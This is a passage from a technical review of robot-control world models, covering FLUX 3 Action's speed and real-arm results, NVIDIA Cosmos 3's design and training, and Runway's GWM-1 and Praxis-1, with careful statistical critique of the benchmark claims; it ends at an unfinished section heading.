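where w is a number greater than 1. For example, if u is 1.0, c is 1.4 and w is 3, the result is 1.0 + 3 · 0.4 = 2.2. The calculation exaggerates whatever difference the instruction makes, so that "pick up the red bowl" has a stronger effect on the movement. It also doubles the cost of every step. Some developers run the two passes side by side to save time, but that requires more hardware.

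Guidance distillation removes the second pass by training a copy of the network to predict the combined result directly. In the example, the copy would output 2.2 in one pass. Le Fil IA reports that the distilled version is 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the base model, close to the theoretical maximum of 2, and scores slightly higher.

Step distillation reduces the number of denoising steps to one. A single step normally lands on an average of the possible outcomes, as in the earlier example, where one step from −1 gave 3 instead of 2 or 4. The average can be dangerous for a robot. If half the demonstrations go around a box on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the box.

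Distillation avoids much of this problem because the copy learns from a finished model instead of from the data. The finished model takes many small steps from −1 and ends at 2 every time. In the simplest form of distillation, the copy therefore has only one correct answer to learn for that starting point and can jump directly to it. The jump is rarely perfect, and the single-step model scores 38.3% ± 0.38 on RoboLab, about 4 points below the guidance-distilled model.

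Black Forest Labs writes that even this faster version outperforms every other open policy, meaning those on the leaderboard in September. It leads Cosmos 3 Nano by 1.5 points, but the standard error of Cosmos 3 Nano's score is about 1.4, so the two could easily be equal. The single-step model scores 4 points lower than the guidance-distilled model but takes less than a third of the computing time.

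### Throughput and reaction time

Black Forest Labs compares speed by real-time factor, the seconds of computing per second of robot motion. Multiplying it by the length of a chunk gives the time the robot waits for one prediction. The figures below are for NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre processor.

| Model | Success on RoboLab | Real-time factor | Chunk | Computing per chunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
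| FLUX 3 Action, guidance-distilled | 42.2% | 0.048 | 2.13 s | 0.10 s |
| FLUX 3 Action, single-step | 37.9% | 0.015 | 2.13 s | 0.03 s |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 0.032 | 1.0 s | 0.03 s |

(The single-step model's score is slightly lower here than in the previous section, presumably because it ran with FP8, a number format that is faster but less exact.)

Cosmos 3 Nano has a real-time factor of 0.150, so the guidance-distilled FLUX 3 Action needs about a third as much computing for the same amount of motion. The base and guidance-distilled versions of FLUX 3 Action ran 1.52 to 3.95 times as fast as Cosmos 3 Nano across the graphics cards Black Forest Labs tested.

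The comparison with π0.5 depends on what the robot has to do. Real-time factor is a good measure of throughput, which matters when one processor controls many robots. If each robot carried out every chunk to the end, one B200 could in principle supply predictions to about 20 robots with the guidance-distilled model, which has a real-time factor of 0.048. It could supply about 31 robots with π0.5 and 66 with the single-step model.

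The longer chunk improves the real-time factor, but it also makes the robot slower to react if it finishes each chunk before looking again. Suppose a mug tips over just after the cameras have taken the images for a new chunk. The robot will move for 2.13 seconds as if the mug were upright, then spend another 0.10 seconds on the next prediction. With π0.5, it would respond after about 1.03 seconds.

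Robots can get around this by carrying out only the start of each chunk, as FLUX-mimic does. If all three models made a new prediction every half second, each second of motion would require about 0.20 seconds of computing for the guidance-distilled model and 0.06 for each of the others. The single-step model would lose its twofold speed advantage over π0.5, which came entirely from its longer chunk. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its speed claim concerns the real-time factor, not the time per prediction.

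Matching π0.5 on speed would still be a good result for the single-step model, since it scores 10 points higher on RoboLab and π0.5 doesn't generate video. Users could check with the published weights whether the model would keep that lead while replanning twice a second.

### Hardware and licence

Because few robots have a B200, Black Forest Labs also timed the model on smaller hardware, down to the RTX 5090 consumer card. According to Le Fil IA, FLUX 3 Action takes 32 GB of graphics memory at the usual precision and 24 GB in FP8. The leaderboard lists 69 GiB for the company's entry, perhaps because the submitted version was set up for accuracy rather than low memory use. Testing the exact version before buying hardware would show how much memory it needs.

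Running the model on a computer that the robot carries is harder. NVIDIA reports that its small 4-billion-parameter model, Cosmos 3 Edge, takes about 1.53 seconds to generate one action chunk on Jetson Thor, a computer made for robots. FLUX 3 Action has nearly twice as many parameters. An arm bolted to a workbench can use a workstation next to it, but a mobile robot would need a fast wireless link to one or a smaller model.

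The model has the same FLUX Kommunity License as Image Klein. If that licence is non-commercial, a university could experiment with the model, but a manufacturer would need an agreement with Black Forest Labs before using it commercially. The company's published fees for its older models depend on the number of images a customer generates, so they don't indicate what a licence for robot control would cost.

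### The test on a real arm

The blind test by Positronic Robotics is the best evidence that the simulated results carry over to a physical robot. Le Fil IA reports that each model made 30 attempts on a physical arm. FLUX 3 Action succeeded 28 times, Cosmos 3 Nano 27 times and π0.5 13 times.

The top two models' scores differ by only one attempt. If their true success rates were 93% and 90%, as these scores suggest, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,100 attempts per model. The gap between FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 is much stronger evidence of a real difference, because two equally good models would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests.

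A close result like this settles little. In Positronic's own research paper, *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) argues that most robot studies make 25 attempts or fewer and record only success or failure, which is too little data to rank similar policies. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference this way would take 600 to 1,500 paired attempts for each object. He proposes recording how long each success takes, because two policies with the same success rate may differ greatly in speed.

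In his benchmark, a Franka arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The policies run in random order within a session, and the people running the test don't know which one is in control. The best of four policies, which included π0.5, took about seven times as long per object as a person steering the same robot. A model that succeeds in 28 of 30 attempts could still be too slow to be useful. If Positronic also timed the attempts with FLUX 3 Action and Cosmos 3 Nano, those times might reveal a difference between the two models that the success counts can't.

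All three models did better on the real arm than in simulation, and for FLUX 3 Action the difference was 50 percentage points. Le Fil IA says this gap is too wide to celebrate yet. It doesn't name the task used on the real arm, but a task that Cosmos 3 Nano completes 90% of the time must be much easier than the average one in RoboLab.

This 50-point gap also contrasts with the BMW study, in which π0.5 matched FLUX-mimic on arms with two-finger grippers. Both studies compared π0.5 with a robot policy built on FLUX 3, so the advantage evidently depends on the robot, the task and how the testers fine-tuned π0.5. Thirty attempts on one arm aren't enough to determine which of these mattered most.

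### Pairing fast control with a reasoning model

Large reasoning models can now control robots to some extent without robot-specific training. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, the company's general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm with a set of paintbrushes. By the fifth iteration, the model had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. Such models plan well but are slow and expensive to run.

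Black Forest Labs tried dividing the work, so that the reasoning model plans and FLUX 3 Action handles the movements. It reports up to 53.64% more success per dollar. Le Fil IA gives the figures that appear to lie behind this claim:

| Setup | Episodes solved | Cost per success | Time per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra at low effort with FLUX 3 Action | 90% | $8.77 | 8 minutes |
| Astra alone at maximum effort | 100% | $13.47 | more than 16 minutes |

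Each success costs $8.77 with the combination and $13.47 with Astra alone. The combination therefore achieves 1.536 times as many successes per dollar, which matches the company's percentage apart from rounding.

Astra ran at low effort with FLUX 3 Action but at maximum effort alone, and lower effort by itself costs less. Isolating the robot model's contribution would require comparing the combination with Astra alone at low effort. If Astra alone then solved only half the episodes, most of the credit would go to FLUX 3 Action, but if it solved 90%, the saving would have come from the lower effort setting.

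Success per dollar also ignores the cost of failure. Over 100 episodes, the combination would cost about $789 and succeed 90 times, while Astra alone would cost $1,347 and succeed every time. The ten extra successes cost about $56 each. That is too much for a robot that sorts toys, but Astra alone would be the cheaper choice for one that could ruin a $500 part. Both are expensive by ordinary standards, since even the combination's $8.77 for eight minutes comes to $66 an hour.

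The top results on the leaderboard suggest that planning may matter more for these tasks than Black Forest Labs' focus on video implies. NVIDIA classifies both AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI as "agentic" language models, meaning a language model directs the robot. AMP1's success rate falls only from 87% on simple tasks to 79% on complex ones, whereas FLUX 3 Action's falls from 49% to 28%. AMP1 also receives depth measurements, and the leaderboard doesn't list cost or computing time, so AMP1 may be far too slow or expensive for a production line. Still, its results show that the simulated arm can do most of the simple tasks, while FLUX 3 Action fails about half of them.

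## NVIDIA Cosmos 3

NVIDIA released the Cosmos 3 family of models on 1 June 2026. It includes Cosmos 3 Nano, which FLUX 3 Action overtook on the RoboLab leaderboard in September. Cosmos 3 is the closest technical counterpart to FLUX 3. Both learn images, video, sound and actions by flow matching, and developers adapt both to robots. NVIDIA has published much more than Black Forest Labs about how it built its models. It also explicitly trains Cosmos 3 to predict the result of a given action, which a simulator must do and an ordinary video generator does not.

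### From video generators to robot policies

NVIDIA's earlier Cosmos models divided the work among separate networks. Cosmos-Predict generated video, Cosmos-Transfer turned signals such as depth maps into realistic footage, and Cosmos-Reason answered questions about what a camera recorded. mimic-video, the forerunner of FLUX-mimic, attached its action decoder to a model from the Predict series.

Cosmos Policy, from early 2026, starts from the same video model but needs no decoder. It stores robot commands in the format of compressed video frames, so the generator can denoise them along with the pictures. It also predicts how well an action will turn out, which lets a robot compare several actions before it moves.

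DreamZero followed in February, presented by Ye and colleagues in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). According to *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026), this world action model builds on Wan2.1, a video generator from Alibaba. An added encoder turns each robot command into a token with the same dimension as the video tokens, and the network denoises both together.

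DreamZero works in chunks, each continuing from the last. A generator that continues from its own predictions accumulates errors. If it places a cup one centimetre too far left in every chunk, the cup is ten centimetres off after ten chunks. DreamZero avoids this by replacing the predicted frames in its memory with what the cameras recorded while the robot moved. A simulator can't make this correction because it has no recording of a real robot acting in a real room.

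*Action Images* (2026) credits DreamZero with good results on tasks and robots it had not trained on, but argues that DreamZero's separate action modules leave much of the video model's knowledge unused. It proposes drawing the commands to the robot as pictures from several viewpoints. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA instead made actions a basic type of data, like video and sound.

### Two networks, one sequence

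NVIDIA's technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), calls the design a mixture of transformers, after the type of network behind most current language and video models. It joins two of them: a reasoner, which handles language, and a generator, which denoises everything else. They work together as follows:

1. Encoders cut the input into tokens. Pictures go through one of two encoders, depending on their role. One extracts their meaning for the reasoner, and the other compresses them into latents for the generator.
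2. The model puts all the tokens into one sequence. Text and any pictures it has to interpret come first, followed by video, sound and actions.
3. The reasoner's weights process the first part of the sequence and the generator's weights process the second.
4. In every layer, an attention operation lets tokens draw information from one another.
5. The reasoner predicts text one token at a time, while the generator predicts the velocity for each noisy token.

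The attention operation in step 4 is the only place where the two networks meet:

reasoner: Attention(Q_R, K_R, V_R)

generator: Attention(Q_G, [K_R; K_G], [V_R; V_G])

Q stands for queries, which describe the information relevant to each token. K stands for the keys that a query can match, and V for the values, which are the information a matching token passes on. The square brackets join two lists. Generator tokens can therefore use the text, but reasoner tokens can't use anything from the generator. NVIDIA also froze the reasoner's weights while pretraining the generator on video.

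Cosmos 3 is therefore one model only in a limited sense. If the generator learns from millions of clips how a glass breaks, that knowledge doesn't reach the reasoner, the half of the model that answers questions about glasses. To use it, the reasoner would have to receive the generated video as a new input.

Each network is a full-sized transformer, so the full model is twice the size of the language model it starts from. Cosmos 3 Edge has 4 billion parameters, Nano 16 billion and Super 64 billion. Nano and Super start from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and Edge starts from a language model NVIDIA trained itself.

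Video, sound and robot commands come at different rates, so the model needs a common clock. NVIDIA's advances six units per second, and each time step adds 6 divided by the number of steps per second for that type of data. Video at 30 frames per second has 7.5 steps per second after compression, so each step adds 0.8. Sound has 25 steps per second, which add 0.24 each, and robot commands at 15 per second add 0.4 each. After one second, all three have reached 6, so a collision and its noise get the same position in time.

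Video still takes up nearly all of the sequence. At 720p and 24 frames per second, one second of video takes about 5,400 tokens, compared with 25 for sound. Sound therefore makes up just under 0.5% of the total, similar to the share Black Forest Labs gives for FLUX 3.

### How one model does several jobs

The user chooses the job by deciding which tokens to supply clean and which the model has to generate.

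| Job | Supplied | Generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision-language model | Text, images or video | Text |
| Video generator | Text, with or without opening frames | Video, with or without sound |
| Video transfer | Text and a control video, such as a depth map | Realistic video |
| Simulator (forward dynamics) | Opening frames and actions | The frames that follow |
| Inverse dynamics | Video | The actions that explain it |
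| Policy | Current view and instruction | Actions and video |

In the notation used earlier for world action models, the policy samples video V and actions A from p(V, A | h, ℓ), while the simulator samples only V, from p(V | A, h, ℓ). Because the simulator takes A as an input, the user can supply a bad action. If the command sends the gripper five centimetres to the left of a mug, a good simulator has to show the gripper closing and missing the mug.

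Actions need a shared format because a car, a person and a robot arm move in different ways. NVIDIA describes a movement with nine numbers, three for the change in position and six for the change in orientation. A robot arm needs a tenth for its gripper. A person needs 57, with nine each for the head and two wrists and three for each of the ten fingertips. Each type of body has its own small input and output layers in the network, and all types share the layers in between.

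### Training data

NVIDIA started with 7.8 billion images and 3 billion source videos, removed duplicates and poor material, and pretrained the generator on 767 million images and 347.7 million video clips. About 139 million of the clips had usable sound.

Much of this sound had little to do with the picture. A narrator may talk over a video, and music can hide the noise of an impact. For the next stage, midtraining, NVIDIA therefore kept only 18.8 million clips with sound. It kept speech that matched a visible speaker's lips and removed background music unless an instrument was in view. Black Forest Labs argues that a network learns about events because picture and sound record the same events. NVIDIA's filtering suggests that in ordinary web video they often don't.

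Action data first appear in midtraining, where they make up a quarter of the training mix. They include 8.4 million episodes, totaling 61,300 hours.

| Source of actions | Hours | Share | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People using their hands, filmed from the head | 41,300 | 67% | Proprietary dataset |
| Driving | 10,000 | 16% | NVIDIA's own vehicles |
| Robots | 5,400 | 9% | Open datasets |
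| Camera movements | 4,600 | 8% | Estimated from pretraining videos |

Robots contribute less than a tenth, and about four-fifths of their hours come from one make, AgiBot. The robot recordings include failed attempts, which matter for a simulator because a model trained only on successful grasps would be unlikely to show a gripper missing.

NVIDIA also added simulated scenes of collisions, liquids, soft materials and machinery, because real footage contains too few examples of rare events. Cosmos 3 therefore learns some of its physics from conventional simulation software, including any errors in the simulations.

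NVIDIA trained Nano on 33.5 trillion tokens in all, using 1,024 of its GB200 processors, and Super on 19.8 trillion, using 2,048. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) gives a rounded figure of 20 trillion and says the action data is what distinguishes Cosmos from a regular video generator.

### Results

The technical report compares Cosmos 3 with general and specialised models. Higher scores are better in every row, but the scales differ between rows.

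| Test | Super | Nano | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General visual reasoning | 73.7 | 69.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.5, Qwen3-VL-32B 72.8 |
| Reasoning about robotics | 57.8 | 55.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2, Qwen3-VL-32B 52.6 |
| Reasoning about driving | 79.3 | 76.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 47.2, Qwen3-VL-32B 40.7 |
| Text to video | 80.0 | 79.4 | Veo 3.1 79.1, Wan2.2 78.0 |
| Image to video | 82.8 | 82.7 | Veo 3.1 82.6, Wan2.2 81.3 |
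| Sound | 7.31 | 7.34 | Veo 3.1 7.45 |
| Predicting video from robot actions | 26.0 | 25.5 | Ctrl-World 23.0 |

NVIDIA built Super's reasoner by training Qwen3-VL-32B further, which raised its score by less than a point in general reasoning and by nearly 39 points in driving. The training data included more than a million of NVIDIA's own driving videos, with explanations of the driver's decisions, so the driving gain probably reflects specialised practice more than a better grasp of the physical world.

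Super has four times as many parameters as Nano but leads it by only 0.6 points in one video test and 0.1 in the other. Nano's longer training may have partly made up for its smaller size.

The last row is the most relevant to calling Cosmos 3 a world model, because it tests predictions for actions that the model didn't choose. NVIDIA fine-tuned both sizes for this test. The scores look like PSNR, a standard measure, in decibels, of how closely predicted frames match real ones. If so, Super's lead of 3 decibels over Ctrl-World, a specialised robot simulator, means about half the squared pixel error:

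10^(−3/10) ≈ 0.50

Black Forest Labs hasn't offered this kind of direct evidence for FLUX 3. But most pixels in a robot video show a table and a wall, so a model could have a low average error and still misplace the edge of a cup by a centimetre, enough to make the robot fail to grasp it.

NVIDIA asked human raters specific questions about generated videos instead of which clip they preferred. In one set of about 13,500 judgements on 1,000 videos, raters answered "yes", "no" or "unclear" to questions about geometry, anatomy, motion and everyday physics. Such answers measure physical accuracy more directly than the preference tests for FLUX 3. NVIDIA also reports first place on Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated clips with footage of real experiments.

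### Turning Nano into a robot policy

To turn Nano into a policy, NVIDIA gave it new input and output layers for one robot's commands and continued training it on DROID, the collection of Franka arm recordings. NVIDIA removed failed demonstrations this time, since a policy should copy only successes.

The policy receives the arm's current position and one image that combines three camera views, with the wrist camera on top and two outside cameras side by side below. It predicts the next 32 joint positions, along with video of what should happen. Four denoising steps are enough, and the system doesn't convert the video into pixels at the end because the robot doesn't need them.

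The robot carries out 15 commands per second (15 Hz), so a full chunk of 32 commands lasts 2.13 seconds, the same as in FLUX 3 Action. Each command gives the arm a new target, but the network makes a prediction far less often, perhaps only once per chunk.

To reach this speed, NVIDIA runs the 16-billion-parameter Nano policy on two RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards and computes the two passes needed for guidance in parallel.

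NVIDIA intends its smaller Edge model for real-time use on a robot's onboard computers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push* (2026) covered the model's launch on 16 July.

### Simulators that respond to the user

The original Cosmos 3 generates a clip as a whole, and its early frames can depend on later ones. That rules out live interaction, because the later frames depend on actions the user hasn't chosen yet. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) introduced versions without this limitation on 5 November.

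*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), NVIDIA's report on these models, describes the conversion. The team first trains Nano further to follow the controls for a particular use. They then block attention to future chunks, so the model can use only the past and the current controls. Next, they distil the model to cut the number of denoising steps, and finally they train it to continue from its own output.

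All three interactive models use four denoising steps per chunk, while the original needed 50, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026).

| Model | Controls | Frames per chunk | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sim-Bimanual | Movements of two robot arms or of the camera | 8 | 48.1 frames per second on one GB300 |
| Sim-Transfer | Depth, outlines or similar images from another simulator | 4 | 15.85 frames per second on one GB200 |
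| Sim-Auto | Road maps with moving vehicles and pedestrians | 12 | 16.7 frames per second on 16 GB200s, for seven cameras and a laser scanner |

Only Sim-Bimanual has to predict how an action affects the objects in a scene. With Sim-Transfer, conventional software calculates the physics and Cosmos makes the result look real. The control video for Sim-Auto already contains the position of every car and pedestrian. Both Sim-Transfer and Sim-Auto can be very useful for training robots and cars, but a realistic collision in their output is mostly evidence about the software that supplied the positions.

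Sim-Bimanual generates frames faster than a 30-frames-per-second video plays them, but it still responds with a delay because it needs all the controls for an eight-frame chunk before it can start. Those frames last 0.27 seconds, and generating them takes another 0.17 seconds. A person steering the arm would notice the delay, but it might not affect a robot policy that sends its commands in chunks.

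Drift and memory limit how long a scene stays consistent. The model drifts because it builds on its own frames, without the camera that corrects DreamZero. Training the model on its own output reduces drift but can't remove it. Memory is a limit because the model may have to discard the oldest frames when its store is full. If the store held ten seconds and the view turned away from a mug for twelve, the model would have no record of the mug when the view turned back. It might generate a different mug or an empty table. Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates worlds that a user can explore, has the same problem.

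The speedup also lowers quality. According to the Korean summary, Sim-Auto scores below the slower model it came from on image quality and laser-scanner output. Its camera views are less consistent with one another than those of an earlier generation of the system.

NVIDIA acknowledges that using such a simulator to train or test robots requires separate validation. One way would be to rank several policies in Sim-Bimanual and on real arms, then compare the rankings. If a policy often knocks cups over on real arms but does well in the simulator, the simulator probably makes the task too easy.

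### Cosmos 3 and FLUX 3 compared

Cosmos 3 contains a complete vision-language model, whereas FLUX 3 uses text mainly as a prompt. Black Forest Labs paired FLUX 3 Action with OpenAI's Astra for planning. The built-in reasoner gives Cosmos 3 more uses, such as checking whether a robot has finished its task, but it gave Nano's policy no visible advantage over FLUX 3 Action on RoboLab's relational tasks.

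NVIDIA is much more open than Black Forest Labs about how it built its model. It has released the weights, training code and synthetic datasets under OpenMDW-1.1, a licence that permits commercial use. Its report gives data mixtures, learning rates and processor counts, none of which Black Forest Labs has published for the main FLUX 3 model.

However, NVIDIA doesn't release the original web images and videos used for training, and two-thirds of the hours of action data come from a proprietary collection. Outsiders can adapt Cosmos 3, but they can't rebuild it or search its training videos, so its original training data is no easier to check than FLUX 3's.

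The difference in openness fits how each company earns money. Black Forest Labs sells access to its models, so a free commercial licence for its best one would undercut its main product. NVIDIA sells the processors that run its models, so it profits from their use whether or not anyone pays for the weights. It recommends Nano for workstations and Super for data centres, and sells hardware for both. A car developer who downloads Sim-Auto for free needs 16 GB200s to simulate seven cameras, and even those don't reach 30 frames per second. In keeping with this business model, NVIDIA's *10M Downloads and Counting* celebrates how widely the models have spread.

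### The Cosmos Coalition

Black Forest Labs is also an NVIDIA partner. On the day it released Cosmos 3, NVIDIA announced the Cosmos Coalition, a group formed to develop open world models. Its founding members include Black Forest Labs, the American video company Runway, Agile Robots, Generalist, LTX and Skild AI.

Coalition members can contribute models, research and evaluation methods. In return, they can use Cosmos 3 technology, NVIDIA's training tools and its DGX Cloud computing service. Runway's *Introducing the Cosmos Coalition* (2026) says the coalition's first project is a base model that Runway and NVIDIA are developing together.

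Black Forest Labs presents FLUX 3 as its own model, trained from scratch with its own method, and announced it only seven weeks after the coalition. Membership in the coalition doesn't mean that FLUX 3 contains parts of Cosmos. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together to build open frontier* lists Black Forest Labs among the founders of an earlier, similar NVIDIA group, which develops general-purpose open models on DGX Cloud.

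Black Forest Labs is probably attracted by computing power and access to robot makers. NVIDIA gains another developer whose models run on its chips, even when those models compete with NVIDIA's own.

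## Runway: from film tools to Praxis-1

Runway, a New York company founded in 2018, is the closest business counterpart to Black Forest Labs. It built its business on video tools for creative work. Trend Hunter's *Runway Launches Its First World Model* names the film studio Lionsgate and the broadcaster AMC Networks among its partners. In November 2026, Runway released the weights of Praxis-1, a robot model that scored higher than FLUX 3 Action on RoboLab.

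Patrick Esser helped develop latent diffusion while working at Runway and later co-founded Black Forest Labs.

### From Gen-4.5 to GWM-1

Runway released the first of its Gen video models in 2023. Gen-4.5 followed in early December 2025 and, according to *Runway releases its first world model*, beat Google's and OpenAI's models on the Video Arena leaderboard. Runway said at the time that it had needed a very good video model before it could build a world model. By July 2026, Gen-4.5 was one of the weaker rivals in Black Forest Labs' preference tests.

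It announced that world model, GWM-1, on 11 December. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a family of models that generate video frame by frame and respond to the user's actions. If f₁ to fₙ are the frames so far and aₙ is the user's latest action, GWM-1 in effect samples the next frame from

p(fₙ₊₁ | f₁, …, fₙ, aₙ)

and then repeats the process with the new frame added. Data Phoenix's *Runway launches GWM-1 models for worlds simulation, robotics and avatar creation* gives the speed as 24 frames per second at 720p, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame.

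The three variants differ mainly in what counts as an action.

| Variant | Starting point | What steers the video | Intended uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GWM Worlds | A still scene | Movement through the scene | Games, virtual reality, training software agents |
| GWM Avatars | A character | Audio, such as speech | Tutoring, customer service, entertainment |
| GWM Robotics | Images of a robot's workspace | Robot commands | Testing robot policies, generating training data |

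GWM Robotics is the clearest example of a simulator that responds to actions, because a user can run two commands from the same starting image and compare the outcomes.

In GWM Worlds, the prompt can also set the rules. The viewpoint stays on the ground if the prompt describes a bicycle ride, but can leave it if the prompt describes flight. This is useful in a game, but training a robot requires a simulator that follows real physics even when the user expects something else.

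Runway says objects in GWM Worlds are still there when the user turns around and comes back. At launch, it showed demonstrations rather than measurements of how long this consistency lasts.

*Runway claims its GWM-1 “world models” can stay coherent for minutes*, a press report on the launch, questioned the word "general" because GWM-1 was three models, each trained separately for a different use. Runway said it was working toward a single model. The report was also sceptical of chief executive Cristóbal Valenzuela's description of GWM-1 as a step toward "universal simulation", because there was no evidence yet that the method would lead that far.

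### Robot tests inside the simulator

Two months later, Runway checked GWM Robotics against real robots. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, took eight vision-language-action models that already had real-world scores from RoboArena, the benchmark that uses physical arms. They ran each policy inside the simulator as follows:

1. GWM Robotics receives the starting images from a real test.
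2. The policy looks at the images and chooses its commands.
3. The simulator generates the video that should result from those commands.
4. The policy chooses its next commands from the generated video, and the cycle continues for up to 30 seconds.
5. About ten people watch the finished video and rate how far the robot got with its task.

The team collected more than 16,000 ratings of 1,450 simulated attempts. Across the eight policies, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The raters correctly identified the best policy, a version of π0.5, and the worst. The simulator ranked some of the other six in the wrong order, but only where their real scores were close.

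This is stronger evidence for a world model than anything Black Forest Labs has published about FLUX 3. The simulator had to accept whatever commands a policy gave it, including bad ones, and it often had to show the robot failing.

Eight policies are still a small sample. A correlation of 0.95 from eight points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues also report that GWM Robotics narrowly beat PolaRiS, a method that builds a 3D copy of each real scene, by 0.986 to 0.98 on a subset of the policies. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few policies. GWM Robotics is more practical because it needs only starting images, while PolaRiS requires someone to scan the scene and set up the objects.

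The correlation can also be high when a simulator makes every task too easy. If three policies score 20, 40 and 60 in reality but 60, 70 and 80 in simulation, the correlation is a perfect 1. A developer could use that simulator to pick the best policy, but not to judge whether it is good enough for a factory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested rankings rather than absolute success rates, and only on tabletop tasks with one type of arm.

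Each policy's score averages about 180 attempts, so mistakes in individual videos can cancel out. A stricter test would replay the commands from a real attempt and check whether the simulated cup ends up where the real one did.

### How Praxis-1 works

Runway next built two more interactive models on its video pretraining: Solaris, which generates software interfaces, and GWM Worlds 2. It announced Praxis-1, its first world action model, on 30 September 2026 and released the weights on 11 November.

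Praxis-1 receives camera images, the robot's state and a written task, and predicts future video and robot commands together. Spider's Web's *Roboty uczą się życia, oglądając filmy w internecie. Tak trzeba żyć* (2026) reports that the model plans 1.6 seconds ahead. After the robot moves, the model receives new camera images and plans again. FLUX 3 Action works in much the same way, predicting 2.13 seconds at a time.

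Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) describes the model as a mixture-of-experts diffusion transformer with 27 billion parameters. A mixture of experts contains several subnetworks and uses only some of them for a given input, so its parameter count is a poor guide to its speed. It can store more knowledge than an ordinary network that needs the same computing per step.

Praxis-1 proposes its own actions, so it is a policy rather than a simulator. Runway cited the 0.95 correlation when it announced Praxis-1, but that result comes from GWM Robotics. Although the two models share Runway's video pretraining, a good score for one is only indirect evidence about the other.

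### Web video in place of robot video

Runway's main claim for Praxis-1 is that ordinary video can replace much of the robot data that developers now collect by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through each task. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) reports that the model learned mainly from third-person video, which shows people and objects from an observer's viewpoint.

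Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports an experiment comparing two kinds of pretraining video. Runway pretrained one series of models on web video and another on video of teleoperated robots, using 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of each. It then fine-tuned each model and measured how far from the target the model placed an object. With 1,000 hours of pretraining video, the average error was 16.1 cm for web video and 16.0 cm for robot video.

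This is a useful kind of experiment, because it changes the pretraining data and compares the results on the same measure.

However, the results are too noisy to support the claim. *Runway Praxis-1*, a critical reading on the Korean PyTorch forum (Park, 2026), estimates the missing values from the chart. With only 10 hours of video, the errors were about 18.2 cm for web video and 18.6 cm for robot video. The standard error of each web-video average was about 1.1 cm.

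If the robot-video averages are equally uncertain, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

√(1.1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.6 cm

and a 95% range of about 3 cm in either direction. The whole benefit of using 100 times as much video was only 2.1 to 2.6 cm. Robot video could therefore have been much better than web video, or worse, without this experiment detecting it. Even the improvement from more web video could be chance, since two equally good models would differ by 2.1 cm or more nearly one time in five. (These calculations treat the measurements as independent. If Runway tested every model on the same 93 cases, the comparison may be somewhat more precise.)

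In Runway's chart, each tenfold increase in web video reduced the error by about 1 cm. At that rate, halving the error from 16 cm to 8 cm would take around 50 billion hours of video. This casts doubt on Runway's conclusion that the amount of general video a model can learn from is now the bottleneck for a capable policy. Three data points are too few for a serious forecast, and a larger network might learn more from each hour. But 16 cm is more than twice the width of a tennis ball, and more robot demonstrations or better fine-tuning may reduce the error more efficiently.

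Park also points out that the announcement doesn't specify the robot, the placement task, or the amount of robot data used in fine-tuning. The amount of data matters most, because a large fine-tuning set could have hidden a real difference between the two kinds of video.

### Fitting the model to a new robot

Runway's weights are a starting point, and developers still have to fine-tune them for their own robot, cameras and tasks. They can retrain the full network or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted network uses

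W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 128,000 numbers between them, or 0.8% as many. Training so few numbers takes much less memory, though it also limits how far the network can change.

The most concrete example comes from Noble Machines, which builds a legged humanoid for heavy work. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) reports that Praxis-1 learned from half an hour of examples to pick up wooden planks one at a time and put them in a container. It succeeded in 15 of 15 attempts, and in 6 of 10 with an untidy pile of planks it had not seen before.

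This is more informative than mimic's July claim about 30 minutes of robot data. But 6 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. The test also lacks a comparison with a simpler policy trained on the same half hour, which would show how much the video pretraining contributed.

Runway's two other launch partners have demonstrated the model without comparable figures. Standard Bots has run it on RO1, its six-joint industrial arm. Ultra has used it on a two-armed robot that packs goods in warehouses. Le Fil Robotique regards Noble Machines' test as a pilot and notes that it came without cycle times.

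Praxis-1 is harder to run than the list of supported hardware suggests. Runway says it works on NVIDIA processors from the B200 down to the RTX 5090 and Jetson Thor, the computer for mobile robots. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, its 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB, but an RTX 5090 has only 32 GB of memory. A user would have to compress the weights or store some of them outside the card's memory, which may reduce accuracy or speed. On Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's much smaller Cosmos 3 Edge already needs about 1.5 seconds per action chunk. Praxis-1 would have to be far more efficient for its size to compute each 1.6-second plan before the previous one ends.

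### Results against FLUX 3 Action

FLUX 3 Action is among the baselines in two of the three main tests.

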